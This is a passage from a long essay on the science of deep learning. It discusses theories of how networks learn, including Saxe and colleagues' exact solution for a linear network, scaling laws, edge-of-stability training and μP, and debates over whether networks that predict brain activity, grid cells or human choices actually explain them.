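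Many people are now looking for principles, though the rewards for building are much greater. In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed modest habits that would help, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter. The leading companies no longer publish the designs of their best models, and this secrecy makes principles harder to find, as it did for alchemists. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that unpublished work is not research, because it is too easy to fool yourself.

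In that conversation, LeCun now describes the pursuit of advanced machine intelligence as a scientific problem that needs conceptual breakthroughs rather than more scale or engineering resources. He does not repeat his claim about engineering and theory. He says that much of science is deciding what to ignore, and mentions the law that predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Carnot likewise ignored the valves and the steam. But LeCun also hopes that trained networks will predict things too complicated for people to derive from equations, though he accepts that they may not explain anything. If they predict well enough, scientists may have less reason to look for a theory, including a theory of the networks themselves.

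### Making a machine and training one

Unlike the parts of engines and aeroplanes, the algorithms in a trained network have no designer. This difference matters to some of the best-known arguments for building.

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor turn faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left wheel speeds up and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. If we cross the wires, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. Someone who saw only the behaviour might say that the first cart was afraid of light and the second was aggressive, and might imagine something complicated inside them.

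Braitenberg argued that it is fairly easy to invent a mechanism and see what it does, but very hard to watch some behaviour and infer the mechanism. This is partly because many mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, and an inventor needs only one of them, while an observer has to work out which one is at work. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is a good argument for building things as a source of ideas, although building a cart that steers towards light doesn't show that a moth is wired in the same way.

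Training a network gives up most of this advantage. The engineer specifies a search, gradient descent finds a mechanism, and the engineer still has to work out how that mechanism works. This is easier than the analysis Braitenberg described, because he was thinking mainly of an observer who could not open the machine. Researchers can also rerun the training, which they cannot do with the evolution of moths. They could train the six-weight adding network a thousand times from different starting weights, count how often it learned each of the two procedures, and see whether adding a few negative numbers to the examples got rid of the faulty one.

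The philosopher Fred Dretske titled a 1994 essay *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. The physicist Richard Feynman had left a similar remark on his blackboard when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." On both views, being able to make a thing, at least in principle, is necessary for understanding it, but neither view implies that it is sufficient. Parents, for example, can make a child without understanding how a child works. Anthropic can make Claude, so it passes Dretske's test, but that does not show that it knows how Claude works.

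Dretske meant something stricter by "make" than the title "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works" suggests. He wanted a recipe for a mind that doesn't include a mind among its ingredients, just as a recipe for a cake can't include a cake. It is unclear whether a language model meets this standard, because its main ingredient is text that intelligent people wrote. AlphaZero meets it more clearly, because it learned chess from the rules and from games against itself. Its makers had a recipe for a strong chess player, but they couldn't tell from the recipe how the player would choose its moves.

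Animal breeders were in the same position. Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with domestic animals and plants, and wrote at length about pigeons. Breeders had produced pigeons with enormous crops and fanned tails by choosing which birds to mate, without knowing how a feather grows. Darwin learned a lot from their work about selection, the part of the process they controlled, but finding out how a pigeon's wing works still required studying the wing.

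## A theory of how networks learn

Like Darwin's theory, a theory of networks might start from the part of the process that people control, which for networks is training. Simon and colleagues see such a theory emerging and call it learning mechanics, because they expect it to resemble the physics of motion. They picture a network's weights as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Gradients push the point as forces push a ball, and it tends to settle where the loss is low.

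They set seven requirements for the theory. It should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the equations of training. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough for experiments to refute it. It should be comprehensive, covering the course of training, the network's internal activity and its final weights in one account. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it fails. Like the gas laws, it would mostly describe averages over a great many parts, and it would predict what usually happens. Earlier theorists tried to prove what would happen in the worst case, but real networks did much better than those proofs guaranteed.

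Nobody has a theory of how networks learn yet. Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an announcement from the organisation where Simon works, says that the field still relies largely on "intuition, folklore, trial and error, and increasing scale". The argument that a theory is coming rests on five kinds of partial success: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, networks so large that they become simpler, regularities in what researchers measure, an understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and universality, the tendency of different networks to learn similar things.

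### Solving a small network exactly

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves the equations that describe how a network learns facts about living things. The network is given an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. It has one hidden layer, and its units are linear, so each one outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, whether that sum is positive or negative. A linear network with two layers of weights can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns very differently.

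Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. To make the numbers easy, suppose that the two animals share 15 properties, the two plants share 15 others, and each item has 2 properties of its own. A list of numbers x identifies the item, and another list y records its properties. The first table of weights, W₁, turns x into the hidden activity h = W₁x. The second, W₂, turns that into the prediction ŷ = W₂W₁x. After each example, gradient descent changes the weights by

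ΔW₁ = λW₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ and ΔW₂ = λ(y − ŷ)hᵀ,

where λ is the learning rate and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

If λ is small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, so only averages matter. Let Σ be the average of yxᵀ, a table of how strongly each property goes with each input. Saxe and colleagues also assume that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, which removes a term from the equations. The weights then change at the rates

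τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Time t is measured in passes through the data, and τ is 1/λ divided by the number of examples. Learning stops when W₂W₁ equals Σ, because the network then reproduces the correlations exactly.

These equations are hard to solve directly because the change in each weight depends on many others. The singular value decomposition, Σ = USVᵀ, gets round this by splitting any table into simple patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of items, given by a column of V, to a group of properties, given by a column of U. The matching number on the diagonal of S is the mode's strength, s. Two of the four modes in the example are broad. One links both animals to the properties typical of animals, and the other does the same for the plants. One of the narrow modes separates the canary from the salmon, and the other separates the oak from the rose.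 Each item has 17 properties and shares 15 with its partner, so the squared strengths of the broad and narrow modes are in the ratio 17 + 15 to 17 − 15, or 16 to 1. The broad modes are therefore four times as strong.

Now rewrite the weights in terms of the modes, as W₁ = RCVᵀ and W₂ = UDRᵀ, where R is any rotation of the hidden units. When we substitute these into the equations, U, V and R all cancel:

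τ dC/dt = Dᵀ(S − DC) and τ dD/dt = (S − DC)Cᵀ.

S has numbers only on its diagonal. If C and D start that way too, they stay that way, and each mode develops without affecting the others. Let c and d be the strength of one mode in the first and second layers. Then

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

What matters for the network's answers is the product a = cd, which measures how much of the mode the whole network has learned. If the layers start out balanced, with c = d, then c² and d² both equal a, and the product rule gives

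τ da/dt = c²(s − a) + d²(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

The network learns a mode at a rate proportional both to how much of it the network already has and to how much is missing. An epidemic spreads in the same way, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it runs out of people to infect. Starting from a small initial value a₀, integration gives the time needed to reach any a,

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))],

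and solving for a gives the whole curve:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

A mode is half learned when a = s/2, which happens at t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀]. In units where the broad modes have strength 4, the narrow ones have strength 1, and a₀ is 0.01, a broad mode is half learned at (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a narrow mode at (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.3τ. The network has almost finished learning what animals have in common before it makes much progress on how a canary differs from a salmon.

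Real networks start with small random weights, which don't quite fit the assumptions about C and D. But the terms that violate them decay during training, and simulations follow the formula closely.

The order comes partly from the network's depth. With one layer of weights, the equation would be τ db/dt = s − b, and every mode would be half learned at about 0.7τ, whatever its strength. With two layers, each layer learns a mode slowly until the other has begun to transmit it, so a weak mode takes a long time to start growing noticeably.

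### Salmon that fly and worms with bones

The same formula predicts mistakes. Only the canary can fly, so the correct answers in the last two columns of this table are 1 and 0.

| Time | Broad modes learned | Narrow modes learned | Prediction that a canary can fly | Prediction that a salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75τ | 50% | 4% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2τ | 97% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 2.3τ | 100% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
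| 4τ | 100% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At 1.2τ the network has learned that one of the two animals flies, but its predictions barely distinguish which one. Its error on the salmon is larger than it was at the start, even though no example showed a salmon flying and its overall error has been falling throughout. This kind of increase never occurs in a network with one layer of weights.

Children do something similar. Saxe and colleagues cite Susan Carey's finding that some children believe worms have bones, which they can't have learned by observing worms. They also cite experiments by Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough as evidence that children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In those experiments, babies towards the end of their first year distinguished toy animals from toy vehicles but not dogs from fish. Other studies describe long periods in which children's ideas barely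 change, followed by sudden reorganisation.

Children also become more cautious about extending new facts. A young child who learns that canaries are warm-blooded may decide that distantly related animals are too, while an older child applies the fact only to close relatives. The network does the same, because it extends a new fact about one item to others in proportion to how similar their hidden activity is. In the example above, a new fact about the canary carries over to the salmon at 95% strength at 1.2τ, but at only 60% when training is complete.

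The theory seems to conflict with the well-known finding that people learn names fastest at a middle level, such as "bird", and learn "animal" and "robin" later. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming comes later than the distinctions infants make, so the findings need not conflict. This reply is incomplete, because people also often learn the middle level first in experiments with invented categories, where researchers control how often each name appears. Saxe and colleagues show that the network will learn the middle level first too if the groups at that level differ from each other in the right way. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure the similarities in advance and use them to predict which level people learn first.

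The evidence from children is suggestive but mostly qualitative. Nobody has measured the modes in a child's surroundings and used them to predict the age at which she will stop believing that worms have bones. She might also believe this because she reasons that worms are animals and animals have bones, not because her learning follows anything like the equation, so Guest and Martin's warning about inferring mechanisms from matches applies here. The mistakes are still better evidence than the order of learning alone. Many theories predict that children will learn the easy distinctions first, but a theory in which children steadily accumulate associations would not predict that they get worse at some facts.

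The derivation also partly answers Green's complaint that no hidden unit in a network accounts for anything in particular. The rotation R is arbitrary, so two of these networks can give identical answers at every stage of training even though none of their hidden units match. Green was therefore right about the units, but each mode accounts for something specific, and we can calculate when the network will learn it.

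The theory includes a threshold below which a category is too faint to learn. In a noisy collection of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can find a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties, but at the same noise level it would miss a category of 30 items that tend to share 30 properties.

A linear network is still a very limited model of a mind. Saxe and colleagues say it will "barely scratch the surface" of how people use meaning, and that it leaves out abilities such as understanding cause and effect and working out what others think. But the pattern of learning does appear in more complicated networks. In earlier simulations, a nonlinear network also separated animals from plants before birds from fish. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), as its title indicates, traces a similar hierarchy in language models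 to which words occur together.

### Networks of infinite width

Another way to simplify a network is to imagine that its hidden layer has infinitely many units, so that only their average behaviour matters. How such a network learns depends on how much each unit counts towards the output. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of a million hidden units and divides the total by 1,000, the square root of a million. If training shifts every contribution by just 0.001 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 1, so the network can learn its task while its hidden units stay almost as random as they were at the start. If the network divides the total by a million instead, each contribution has to change by about 1 for the same effect, so the hidden units have to learn something.

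Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with only 3. They compared two runs that differed only in a multiplier on the network's output. When the multiplier was 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When it was 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

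Lazy training is easy to analyse, and theorists can accurately predict how well a lazy network will do on new data. Its hidden units don't adapt to the task, though, so it often needs far more examples than real networks do. Rich training is closer to practice, but theorists can solve it only in special cases. Many theorists also assume that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones, as a weather model with a coarse grid approximates the continuous air. Simon and colleagues grant that nobody has proved this, and say that it would be refuted if finite size had some lasting benefit that engineers couldn't get in any other way.

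### Scaling laws

A network's loss falls predictably as engineers increase the data, the number of weights or the computing power. For language models, the loss above the floor set by the unpredictability of language itself is proportional to P^(−α), where P is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. Companies use these scaling laws to plan training, but they find α by experiment. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict it in realistic settings.

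*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted it in two cases. The paper argues that more data lets a network use words further back in the text. Nearby words tend to be related, and the correlation weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P words also contains chance correlations of a size proportional to 1/√P. The network can't use a real correlation weaker than this noise, so the furthest useful distance is the n at which n^(−β) equals 1/√P, and it grows as P^(1/(2β)).

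The second factor is how much extra context helps predict the next word. Given the last n words, uncertainty about that word falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ). Combining the two factors gives α = γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured these numbers in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and in a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so α should be about 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a network use context about 3.7 times as long and reduce its excess loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia, the predicted α is 0.141, so the same increase in text should reduce excess loss by about 28%. They then trained networks on different amounts of text from each dataset, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

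The result is impressive because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the curves. However, Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate one of its ingredients, γ, from the losses of trained models, because counting long phrases directly would take an impossible amount of text. They got similar values with several network designs, which suggests that γ depends on the text rather than the network. The experiments were also small. The useful context was only a few dozen words or word fragments long, while large companies train models on trillions and let them read more than 100,000 at once. The cause of scaling laws in general is still unsettled, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in the losses of networks trained on random walks through a graph, even where the data contained none.

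*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response from a researcher in the field, calls the exponent α a good test of any theory because it has to combine everything about the data, the architecture and the learning rule. Cagnetta and colleagues' result makes that less clear, because in their formula α depends only on the text. It should therefore be the same for every architecture that learns quickly enough from the context available to it. We would then learn a lot about language from a correct prediction, but rather little about the network.

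The same response mentions the idea that a smooth fall in loss is the sum of many sudden improvements. The linear network shows how this could work. It learns each mode in a fairly sudden burst, but if it learned thousands of modes of different strengths one after another, its loss would fall gradually.

### Learning at the edge of stability

Researchers have also found a regularity in how a network's weights change during training. A simple case helps to explain it. In a valley where the loss is ½kx², x is the distance from the bottom and k measures how sharply the sides curve. The gradient is kx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηk)x. If η is 0.1 and k is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and the point bounces from side to side as it approaches the bottom. Raising k to 21 changes the multiplier to −1.1, so each bounce takes the point further away.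 The boundary between approaching the bottom and moving away from it is k = 2/η, which here is 20.

Networks can train successfully without a learning rate small enough to stay well below this boundary. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs, and measured the curvature in the sharpest direction during training. At every learning rate they tried, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The bouncing did not ruin the training, because real valleys are not perfectly regular. Later work showed that the bouncing pushes the weights towards gentler slopes, which brings the curvature back down.

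Theorists can now predict these movements in some detail. They have proved that the curvature keeps rising in some linear networks, but they can't yet explain why it does in realistic ones. The cleanest results come from training in which every step uses all the data, whereas engineers normally use a small batch for each step.

### Learning rates that carry over

The most useful product of the theory so far is a method for choosing the learning rate of a very large network. Engineers can't afford to train such a network many times with different rates, and the best rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. These movements tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add. The output of a unit with 16 times as many inputs therefore changes about 16 times as much per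 step, unless engineers divide the learning rate by 16.

Maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of such corrections. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes using it on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers searched for good settings on a version only 256 units wide and transferred them to the full model. Their first attempts to train the full model often became unstable. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly documented language models have used variants of μP, and that several commercial ones probably have too. Researchers are still adapting it, as in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

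The method works, but apparently not for the reason its inventors gave. Kosson and colleagues measured how well the updates line up with the inputs while a language model trains, and found that the assumption behind μP holds only briefly at the start. After that, the correction makes the steps of a wide network too small. Weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can fix this. The version that works well with μP gradually cancels the correction. They conclude that μP mainly gives training a gentle start, and they could get most of the benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research showing that the transfer works mainly early in training.

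*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate approaches a fixed value as network width increases. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that the proof covers only linear networks whose first and last layers stay fixed during training, and that the general question remains open.

This episode is a good example of Guest and Martin's point about the two clocks. Learning rates carried over, as the theory predicted, but mostly because of a different mechanism from the one it proposed. The episode also counts in the field's favour, because the theory was precise enough for somebody to measure its central assumption and find that it failed.

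### How well the objections stand up

Simon and colleagues reply to five objections, the first being that clever people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that large networks are recent, that many more scientists now study them, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons to keep looking, but they don't show that a theory exists. *Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, says that theorists already had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016 and that most of it turned out to be irrelevant. The better answer is that the new results differ in kind, because anyone can test them by training a network and, for example, checking whether its curvature stops rising at 2/η.

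Critics also complain that theorists understand only toy networks, which are nothing like a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of small pieces can be useful before anyone understands the whole. μP is their strongest example, though Kosson and colleagues' finding weakens it. The LessWrong reviewer finds it ironic that "the applications they point to are so weak" in a paper with such a confident title, and adds that engineers could have found μP by experiment or with a very simple model. The second point seems unfair, because simplicity is a virtue in a model that leads to a rule saving a company many expensive trials, and Simon and colleagues themselves ask for simple theories.

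The objection about levels is harder to answer. A theory of weights and gradients might be too detailed to explain what people want to know, such as why a model lies or how it proves a theorem. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of learned mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they want work in each field to inform the others. The comparison is reasonable, but it partly supports the objection. Physics limits what a heart can do, but nobody used the laws of motion to work out that the heart is a pump. The LessWrong reviewer says that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and that even if it succeeded completely, it would fall short of a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues do hope to explain how such algorithms form during training, which is a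 more modest goal than identifying them.

Other critics think the explanation lies in the data. In 2016 researchers showed that networks can memorise photographs with random labels, where there is nothing general to learn. So the same network and learning rule can either generalise or only memorise, depending on the data. A commenter on the LessWrong review argues that theorists' difficulty in saying anything about the best language models is evidence that the complexity is in the data. The reviewer answers that the learner matters too, since a rock won't generalise from any amount of data.

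Simon and colleagues say we need both theories, and the linear network shows they are right. The strengths of its modes come entirely from the data. If canaries and salmon had less in common, the network would learn to tell them apart sooner. But the long delay between broad and narrow modes comes from having two layers, and it disappears in a network with one. The theory of data is the less developed of the two. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* says no existing theory of data is satisfying, and Cagnetta and colleagues' two exponents are far from describing everything in a library.

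The last objection is that AI will explain deep learning before we do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning on its own, and expected human experts to stay involved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes that forecast look less reliable. But the proof also supports their other point, that people will need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI systems. A theory of training as hard to read as that proof might be correct and still leave us unable to check whether a model is safe.

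Simon and colleagues list ten basic questions that remain open, and expect answers within a decade. Theorists have no general way to solve networks that are both deep and nonlinear, as all the useful ones are. They believe training favours simple solutions, but they can't say exactly what "simple" means. They also have no agreed definition of a feature, although much research on networks consists of looking for features.

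### Training and intelligence

If the programme succeeds, theorists will be able to predict from the data and the architecture what a network will learn and when. Simon and colleagues hope that its principles "may also shed light on our own biological intelligence". Huang (2024), a physicist who also favours simple mathematical models, is more doubtful. In *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, he thinks that artificial and natural intelligence may follow different principles, and that a unified account of neural computation may be impossible. His list of what a theory of intelligence must explain begins with how networks represent things and how they generalise, which learning mechanics addresses. But it also includes learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, distinguishing causes from correlations, the brain's internal model of the world, and subjective experience.

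Acquiring an ability is also different from using it. The equation for the linear network predicts when the network will learn that salmon can't fly, but it doesn't explain how a person or a machine might combine that fact with others to solve an unfamiliar problem. A theory of training could in principle predict the loss of the next language model to three decimal places without explaining how the model would prove a theorem.

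Some results might nevertheless apply beyond networks. The linear network's delay in learning fine distinctions comes from having two adjustable stages in a row, each of which learns faster when the other is already contributing. Those stages needn't be made of artificial units. If the brain learns in the same way, it should also learn strong patterns first, whatever its neurons are doing in detail. The principle would then apply to a large class of learners, though not to those that learn through a single stage or by reasoning from a few examples.

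The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues describes how well some networks learn from a text, but the best possible learner might need much less text. They raise the possibility that the formula is a limit on all learners, like the one Carnot proved for engines, since a learner seemingly couldn't use a relation between words a given distance apart if the text is too short to reveal it. But they also describe a counterexample. In simple artificial languages built from nested phrases, transformers improve with more data at the rate the formula predicts, while convolutional networks improve faster because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs and can therefore combine evidence from many places.

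## Whether networks that predict brains and behaviour explain them

Even without a theory of learning, neuroscientists could compare networks with brains. They found that a network trained only to recognise photographs could predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system would respond to the same photographs, and could do so better than models designed for the purpose. Guest and Martin's clock example shows that this kind of match can't by itself reveal the brain's mechanism. Such a match might still contribute to an explanation, depending on how researchers obtained it and what else they tested.

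Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, argued that understanding how the brain processes information requires models that can perform cognitive tasks. They credited the argument to the psychologist Allen Newell, who complained in 1973 that his colleagues tested one small hypothesis after another without combining the results. A model that recognises objects has to combine them. Most psychological theories of vision don't, and they can't be used to identify the objects in an ordinary photograph.

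### Scoring a network against a brain

Researchers show a monkey several thousand pictures while electrodes record from its inferotemporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the pathway that recognises objects. They show the same pictures to a network and record the activity of its units. For each neuron, they then look for a weighted sum of unit activities that comes close to the neuron's response:

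r̂(s) = w₁a₁(s) + w₂a₂(s) + … + b,

where s is a picture, a₁(s) is the activity of the first unit, and r̂(s) is the predicted response. They choose the weights w and the constant b using some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. The score also has to allow for noise, because a neuron never responds in quite the same way twice. If 80% of a neuron's variation depends on the picture, and the network's predictions account for 40%, the score is 50%.

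Daniel Yamins and colleagues made this method famous in 2014. They used recordings from two macaques looking at 5,760 images of 64 objects. Their network had learned to recognise other objects and had never been fitted to neural data, yet its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. An intermediate layer was good at predicting V4, an earlier stage of the same pathway. The team also compared thousands of candidate networks and found that those that recognised objects better usually predicted IT better. It seemed that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by making networks better at recognising objects.

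That trend has ended. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that as networks reached and passed human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision levelled off, and declined on some measures. In a 2025 comparison of more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that larger networks kept getting closer to people's judgements about what was in a picture, but their scores on neural recordings stopped improving.

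The scores also barely distinguish between networks. In 2021 Katherine Storrs and colleagues compared nine network designs with scans of human IT. Once they had trained the networks and fitted them to the scans, all nine did equally well. This is evidence that something the designs share matters, such as layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the nine as a model of the brain. Fitting adds to the problem because a weighted sum can amplify features that the network itself barely uses. A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's activity predicts a neuron's response well, but the network may be using other information to recognise the object.

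### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) criticised the whole approach of judging networks by how well they predict brains and behaviour. They objected that such scores don't test any hypothesis about which features of a picture produce the match. The paper drew dozens of published replies. Its main target is Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour. Some of the benchmark's data came from an experiment that altered pictures in 17 ways, such as turning photographs into line drawings, to test whether networks rely on shape as people do. But Brain-Score averaged the 17 conditions and then averaged the result with another study, so line drawings counted for only 1/34 of the behavioural score, and a network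 could fail completely on them with little effect on its ranking.

Ordinary photographs can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture, because almost everything shaped like a cat is also covered in cat fur. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, matched the shape only 22% of the time and the texture otherwise.

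In another experiment, Gaurav Malhotra, Bowers and others changed the arrangement of an object's parts. People readily notice a change in how two parts are related, but are much less sensitive to a change of the same size that leaves the relation intact. The networks were equally sensitive to both. Training them on objects that could be told apart only by such relations did not make them sensitive to relations in general.

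Some of the same researchers showed that a network could score well without recognising objects the way a brain does. They added a small patch to each training picture, in a position that indicated its category, and the network learned to classify the pictures by the patch's position and ignore the object. They then arranged the positions so that categories that produce similar activity in a monkey's neurons had patches close together. The network's pattern of similarities now resembled the monkey's, although monkeys don't recognise objects by looking for patches. Bowers and colleagues conclude that existing networks explain almost nothing that psychologists have discovered about vision.

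James DiCarlo, Yamins and others who work on Brain-Score replied that the critics had offered no alternative that could recognise what was in a photograph. They also thought that building a separate model for each psychological finding would be a step backwards, and proposed adding more experiments to the shared benchmark. Adding experiments would help, as long as people look at each result separately. If the new results are only averaged with the rest, each will count for even less than the line drawings did.

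Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network refutes only that network. Geirhos's experiment supports this view. He retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The retrained network classified by shape 81% of the time, so the original preference for texture had come largely from the training pictures.

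*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) concedes even more to the critics, finding that networks' strategies become less like ours as the networks get larger and more accurate. But it argues that better data and learning algorithms can reverse this. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, blame the task. They say that vision evolved to help animals understand scenes and act skilfully, so researchers should test networks on problems that depend more on these abilities.

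These are good reasons to keep using networks, but anyone who gives them concedes most of what Bowers and colleagues say about the ones we have. We learned more from Geirhos's retraining than from any of the scores, because he changed one thing and saw the effect. But if researchers keep adjusting the training until a network passes the shape test, we learn little about human vision from its passing. They need to check the network against a finding they did not use to make the adjustments.

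### Eleven thousand networks and a grid

A foraging rat keeps track of where it is, even in the dark, by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Some neurons near the hippocampus, called grid cells, may help it do so. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes each grid cell as firing whenever the rat is at any corner of an imaginary triangular grid covering the floor, and proposes a hand-designed circuit that would behave this way.

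In 2018 two groups trained networks to do path integration and found units that fired in grid-like patterns. Nobody had designed the patterns, so it looked as though brains have grid cells because grids are a good solution to the problem. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found similar units in networks that navigated by sight and even in some with non-spatial tasks. According to the abstract, though, the navigating networks developed these units "under a proper setting of training parameters".

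In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete, who had helped design the 2008 circuit, reported training more than 11,000 networks to test how much the settings mattered. Nearly 90% learned path integration, but only about 10% developed grid-like activity, even counting networks in which a single unit showed it.

Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the form of the network's output. No grids appeared when the network had to output its position as a pair of coordinates. They did appear when it had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which are neurons that each fire in one part of a room, but only if the researchers made each cell active at the centre of its region and suppressed in a ring around it. Real place cells are not known to have such rings. Their regions also vary in size, and when Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells regions with a realistic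 variety of sizes, the grids disappeared.

The mathematics of the last section helps to explain why the ring matters. A linear network learns the strongest patterns in its targets first. If identical place cells cover a room evenly, those patterns are waves. Suppose the profile of each cell is a narrow bell curve of width σ₁ minus a broad one of width σ₂ with the same total volume. The strength of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

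exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

Without the ring, there is only the first term, which is largest when k is zero. The strongest pattern is then completely flat. With the ring, the strength is zero at k = 0 and reaches its maximum at

k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

If the widths σ₁ and σ₂ are 12 and 17 centimetres, the strongest wave repeats every 64 centimetres. Units whose activity can't be negative do best by combining three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which produces a pattern whose peaks form a triangular grid. The grid's spacing follows from these widths, which the researchers chose.

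Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out this theory in 2019, replied that grids appeared in the new experiments exactly where the theory predicted. This rebuts the suggestion that grids are a fluke. But it doesn't support the claim that path integration explains why rats have grid cells, because in their theory the grid comes largely from the form of the targets.

Later work supports the narrower claim that path integration may explain why the grids of different cells line up, as they do in rats. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), networks that only have to encode position efficiently can produce triangular grids, but the grids of different cells point in different directions. In networks that also have to do path integration, the grids line up. Other features still need explaining. Rats have several groups of grid cells with different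 spacings, while the standard networks trained on ringed place cells produce only one group, and some of the models with several groups had the division built in. No one has reported a trained network that updates its position the way hand-designed circuits do, using cells that respond to both place and direction.

### Predicting ten million choices

In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues applied the same approach to behaviour. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of the model that Goodfire studied, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. More than 60,000 participants had made over ten million choices, such as which slot machine to play or whether they had seen a word before. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next from a description of the experiment and what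 the participant has done so far.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not been trained on. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for each experiment scored 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. It beat those models in all but one of the experiments. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

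Part of Centaur's success may come from having access to each participant's earlier choices. Suppose someone playing two slot machines stays with the same machine 80% of the time. A rule that gives a probability of 80% to whichever machine the person played last would score 0.50, without explaining why people stick with a machine. A harder test is to let the model play the whole game by itself. When Sabrina Namazova and colleagues did this in 2025, Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's.

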